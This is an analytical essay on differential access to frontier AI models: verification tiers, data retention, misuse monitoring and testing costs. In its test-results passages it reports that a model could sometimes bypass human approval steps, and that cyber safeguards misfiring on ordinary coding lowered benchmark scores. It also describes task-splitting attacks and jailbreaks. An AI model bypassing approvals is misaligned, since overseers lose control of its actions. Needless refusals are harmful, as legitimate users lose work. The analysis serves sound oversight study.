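The November models use the same basic design. Opus 4.8 still answers the cyber requests that Fable 5.2's safeguards catch, and the newer Opus 5 answers the biology requests they catch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

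Vetted security workers now apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The "defense" in its lowest tier refers to defending computers, not to the military.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main checks | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Photo ID or business registration; a description of the work | None by default |
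| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Evidence of skill, such as certified testers or published work; staff background checks | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems and payment networks | Organisations | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government | 25 |

An independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can apply for nearly the same version of the model that only about 50 organisations had in April. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Glasswing members, however, move into Specialized Access, where the model will do far more.

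Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email, limits the recipient to the uses described in the application. The company monitors use and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. It still forbids extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data at every tier, and security firms need separate approval before using the model for clients.

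### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI uses a similar system for hacking abilities. Axios reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who enrolled in both companies' programs, considers them alike.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is only for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI then considers their governance, biosafety and security controls. An independent biologist without such an agreement is ineligible, however good their safety record.

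Google doesn't appear to have published access tiers for Gemini as detailed as Anthropic's, though in April 2025 it offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations and professionals who applied. Google also sells access to Claude, and companies that want the Cyber Verification Program through Google's Agent Platform must share their data with Anthropic.

### Compulsory data retention and its exceptions

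An attacker can split a job into dozens of innocent-looking questions that reveal the plan only when read together. For this reason, Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all business traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for 30 days. It promised not to train models on the data. Anthropic says that nobody at the company can read the conversations by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers can open one if a system flags it, and that each access is recorded in a tamper-proof log.

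Many businesses had bought Claude on the understanding that Anthropic would keep none of their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that data kept for safety monitoring might also become visible to the government. By September, Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement after what CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes as pushback from enterprises.

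The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls while automated systems check it for misuse. Anthropic says it developed the safeguards with more than 100 customers (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). They entered public beta on 24 November (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026). OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

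The new system shifts the work of reviewing alerts to the customer. Alerts go to the customer's own staff, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank can have staff review alerts around the clock, but a small company may leave them unread over a weekend.

Until the system is generally available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had that arrangement can keep it, even for Mythos 5.2. Some users of the least restricted model are therefore also among the least monitored. Anthropic has vetted them, but vetting offers little protection if someone steals their login.

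### Three rules for sorting users

Developers are using three rules at once to divide access. The first is dangerous capability, which determines what Fable withholds from everyone. Setting that threshold is partly a matter of judgment. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 for biological danger, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model hadn't crossed Anthropic's next biology threshold, but wanted to know what number would have crossed it.

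Identity checks, background checks and professional credentials help establish whether a user can be trusted. Access also depends on commercial or government status. Users on Claude's free plan cannot join the cyber program, and only organisations with API or Enterprise accounts can reach its upper tiers. Government ties can help or hurt an applicant. American officials help review candidates for Specialized Access, but according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on.

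The table shows which of the five assurance claims each tier's own checks leave untested.

| Tier | Main sorting rule | Claims its own checks leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Dangerous capability | Data security, reliability, user welfare, human control |
| Mythos inside Claude Security, a code scanner | Commercial status | Data security, reliability of the patches, user welfare |
| Defense Access and Red Team Access | Trust in the user | Reliability, user welfare, human control |
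| Specialized Access | Trust and government approval | Reliability, user welfare, human control |
| Anthropic's life-sciences program | Trust, with the US government as a partner | Reliability, user welfare, human control |
| OpenAI's life-sciences program | Commercial status, then trust | Reliability, user welfare, human control |
| Military versions | Government status | User welfare, misuse by the customer itself |

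Tests of the shared model fill some of these gaps. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on user wellbeing and bias, with mixed results compared with Mythos 5. The company also tests for hidden instructions and failures of human control, and found that Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approvals, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*. But the tiers themselves are almost entirely about misuse. Even where the table lists a tier as checking data security, much of the evidence is weak because applicants attest to their own controls.

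The safeguards can also affect reliability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to hacking. The gap would matter to a company choosing Fable for ordinary programming, and in this case Anthropic published both scores.

### Five deployments in two orders

Sorting deployments by market can give very different results from sorting them by danger. Suppose five organisations deploy the same model. One runs a public chatbot. A bank runs an agent that answers customers and can block cards or issue small refunds. A hospital uses an assistant that drafts advice for doctors. A cyber-defense team runs an agent that tests live systems for hours at a time, and a military uses a tool that drafts plans for an officer to approve.

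The table scores each from 1 to 3 on severity (the worst plausible harm), reach (how many people a failure could affect, including outsiders), autonomy (how much the system does without a human check), and irreversibility (how hard the damage is to undo). The scores are rough judgments.

| Deployment | Market | Severity | Reach | Autonomy | Irreversibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-defense team | Enterprise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
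| Military planning tool | Defense | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Public chatbot | Consumer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Hospital assistant | Enterprise | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Bank's agent | Enterprise | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The cyber-defense team, the hospital and the bank are in the same market, but they rank first, fourth and last by danger. The chatbot and the military tool are in different markets but tie for second, because the chatbot's very wide reach offsets its lower severity. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them gives the same order.

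The ranking depends on the scoring criteria and on what each deployment is permitted to do. If severity were the only criterion, the military tool would tie with the cyber-defense team, and the chatbot would rank below both. If the military tool could issue orders without an officer's approval, its autonomy score would rise to 3 and its total to 11. A deployment's grade therefore has to change when its permissions change, even if the customer and the model stay the same.

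Anthropic designed its tiers for users like the cyber-defense team, so they suit that team best. The hospital and the bank would both get Fable by default, and the tier doesn't require more evidence from the hospital than from the bank. The hospital may even get worse service. Before the August changes announced in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), questions about lab results and symptoms often went to the weaker model. The military tool would probably reach its users through a separate contract, where accreditation focuses on data security.

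### The case for differential access

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for a developer deliberately giving some users more capability than others. The case for it is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Suppose important software has 1,000 unknown flaws, and defenders with a new model can fix a tenth of those remaining each week. An eight-week head start would leave about 430 flaws for attackers to look for, compared with all 1,000 if everyone got the model on the same day.

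The benefit of access tiers shrinks if companies are slow to install patches, and it ends when a rival releases an equally capable model without similar safeguards. But having no tiers is often worse for the public too, because a developer would have to either withhold the model from everyone or release its most dangerous abilities to everyone.

**Vetting favours large or allied organisations.** Glasswing began with big companies, and Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first. Anthropic has since addressed much of this objection. It says individuals can join the lowest tier, small testing firms can qualify for Red Team Access with two certified testers and a record of recent work, and small groups studying rare diseases may get exemptions from the biology classifiers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced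 $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Anthropic has done less to address the objection for foreign applicants. It considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, so a competent power company may miss out on access because of where it operates.

**False alarms burden legitimate researchers.** Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, replies that the realistic alternative to Fable was Opus, not Mythos, and that a user whom the classifiers send back to Opus 5% of the time is better off than one who has to use Opus all the time. This is true for most people, but for a biologist whose work constantly triggers the classifiers, Fable may be no better than Opus and more expensive. The September changes helped security researchers more than biologists doing research and development, whose requests still go to Opus unless they join the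 life-sciences program. Even approved security users can expect some mistaken blocks.

Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials. Its seat limits reduce the number of logins a thief could target, and Defense Access currently requires API keys to expire within seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would still work for three and a half days on average, which is long enough for an automated attack. From 15 December, Defense Access will ban such keys and require phishing-resistant logins. These are good protections, but monitoring has to catch whatever gets past them, and some customers are exempt from retention.

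Providers can better protect against stolen logins by giving users the model's results without letting them prompt it. Claude Security's users get a list of flaws and suggested patches from Mythos, so a thief with their login can't directly ask it for an attack plan. The thief could still steal the list of flaws, and the restriction makes the tool useless for unusual research.

Fewer safeguards for powerful users may raise total risk. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public is malicious, and 1% of malicious users succeed despite safeguards. Vetting reduces the malicious share to one in 100,000, but half of them succeed once the safeguards are lifted. The average vetted user is therefore five times as likely to carry out a successful attack as the average public user. But with 100 million public users and 10,000 vetted ones, the expected number of successful attacks is 100 from the public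 tier and 0.05 from the vetted tier.

The vetted tier's low number of attacks is less reassuring once severity is counted. If an attack by a powerful organisation does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the tier's 0.05 attacks are equivalent to 50 ordinary attacks. The small number of users is a good answer when they are penetration testers with limited means, but a much weaker one when the user is a state, especially if its version refuses less and the developer can't see the prompts. Nobody has published a convincing answer for that case.

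### Design options and their costs

One option is to require every tier to pass the same minimum set of tests. These would cover all five claims and examine the product as customers receive it, including the fallback model and any changed safeguards. The bank's agent would need little further testing. The public chatbot would need additional testing of long conversations because so many people use it, even though it has the most safeguards.

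Access tiers add to testing work mainly by increasing the number of versions. The Cyber Verification Program covers four models in three tiers, which makes 12 versions before counting the biology program. It takes roughly 23,000 trials to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, so if each version needed that many, testers would have about 276,000 conversations to grade. At a minute each, that is 4,600 hours of work for a single claim. A developer could test the shared model thoroughly and repeat only the tests that a changed safeguard might affect. That would take much less work, but it would miss unexpected side effects, like the loss of coding performance in Fable 5.1.

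A second option is to require extra tests for each safeguard that a developer removes. If the cyber classifiers no longer apply to Mythos users, safety depends more on the remaining protections. Testers could take over an approved account, with the customer's consent, and see how long it takes anyone to notice. They could also check whether the model still refuses to help with extortion and mass destruction, which every tier forbids. For a military version with fewer refusals, they could mix unlawful requests with lawful ones and measure how often the model accepts the former or refuses the latter. The level of testing would then depend on a known change to the product, so nobody would have to predict every use, as they would under aviation-style grading.

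These tests take time, which shortens the defenders' head start. In the earlier example, a two-week delay would cut the head start from eight weeks to six and leave about 530 flaws instead of 430. The developer may also earn little from a tier with 25 seats per customer, so it would have to recover the cost of testing from other customers or persuade a government to pay. Classified versions would need testers with security clearances, who are scarce.

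Developers could also share incident findings across tiers. A technique that only defeats Fable's classifiers is irrelevant to Mythos users who don't have them. But if the shared model bypasses an approval step at a bank, hospitals and military planners using the same model need to know. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse and to share the safeguards it builds in response, but it hasn't made an equally broad promise to hospitals or banks.

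Sharing details of an unrepaired flaw risks leaking them. If a developer sent them to 200 organisations and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Waiting until after the repair would avoid this but leave the other customers exposed in the meantime. A short warning that names the affected function but not the technique would be a reasonable compromise. Customers may still resist reporting their own incidents for fear of lawsuits. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, they will also hold the evidence, so the developer may need a contractual right to be told about serious alerts in order to have anything to share.
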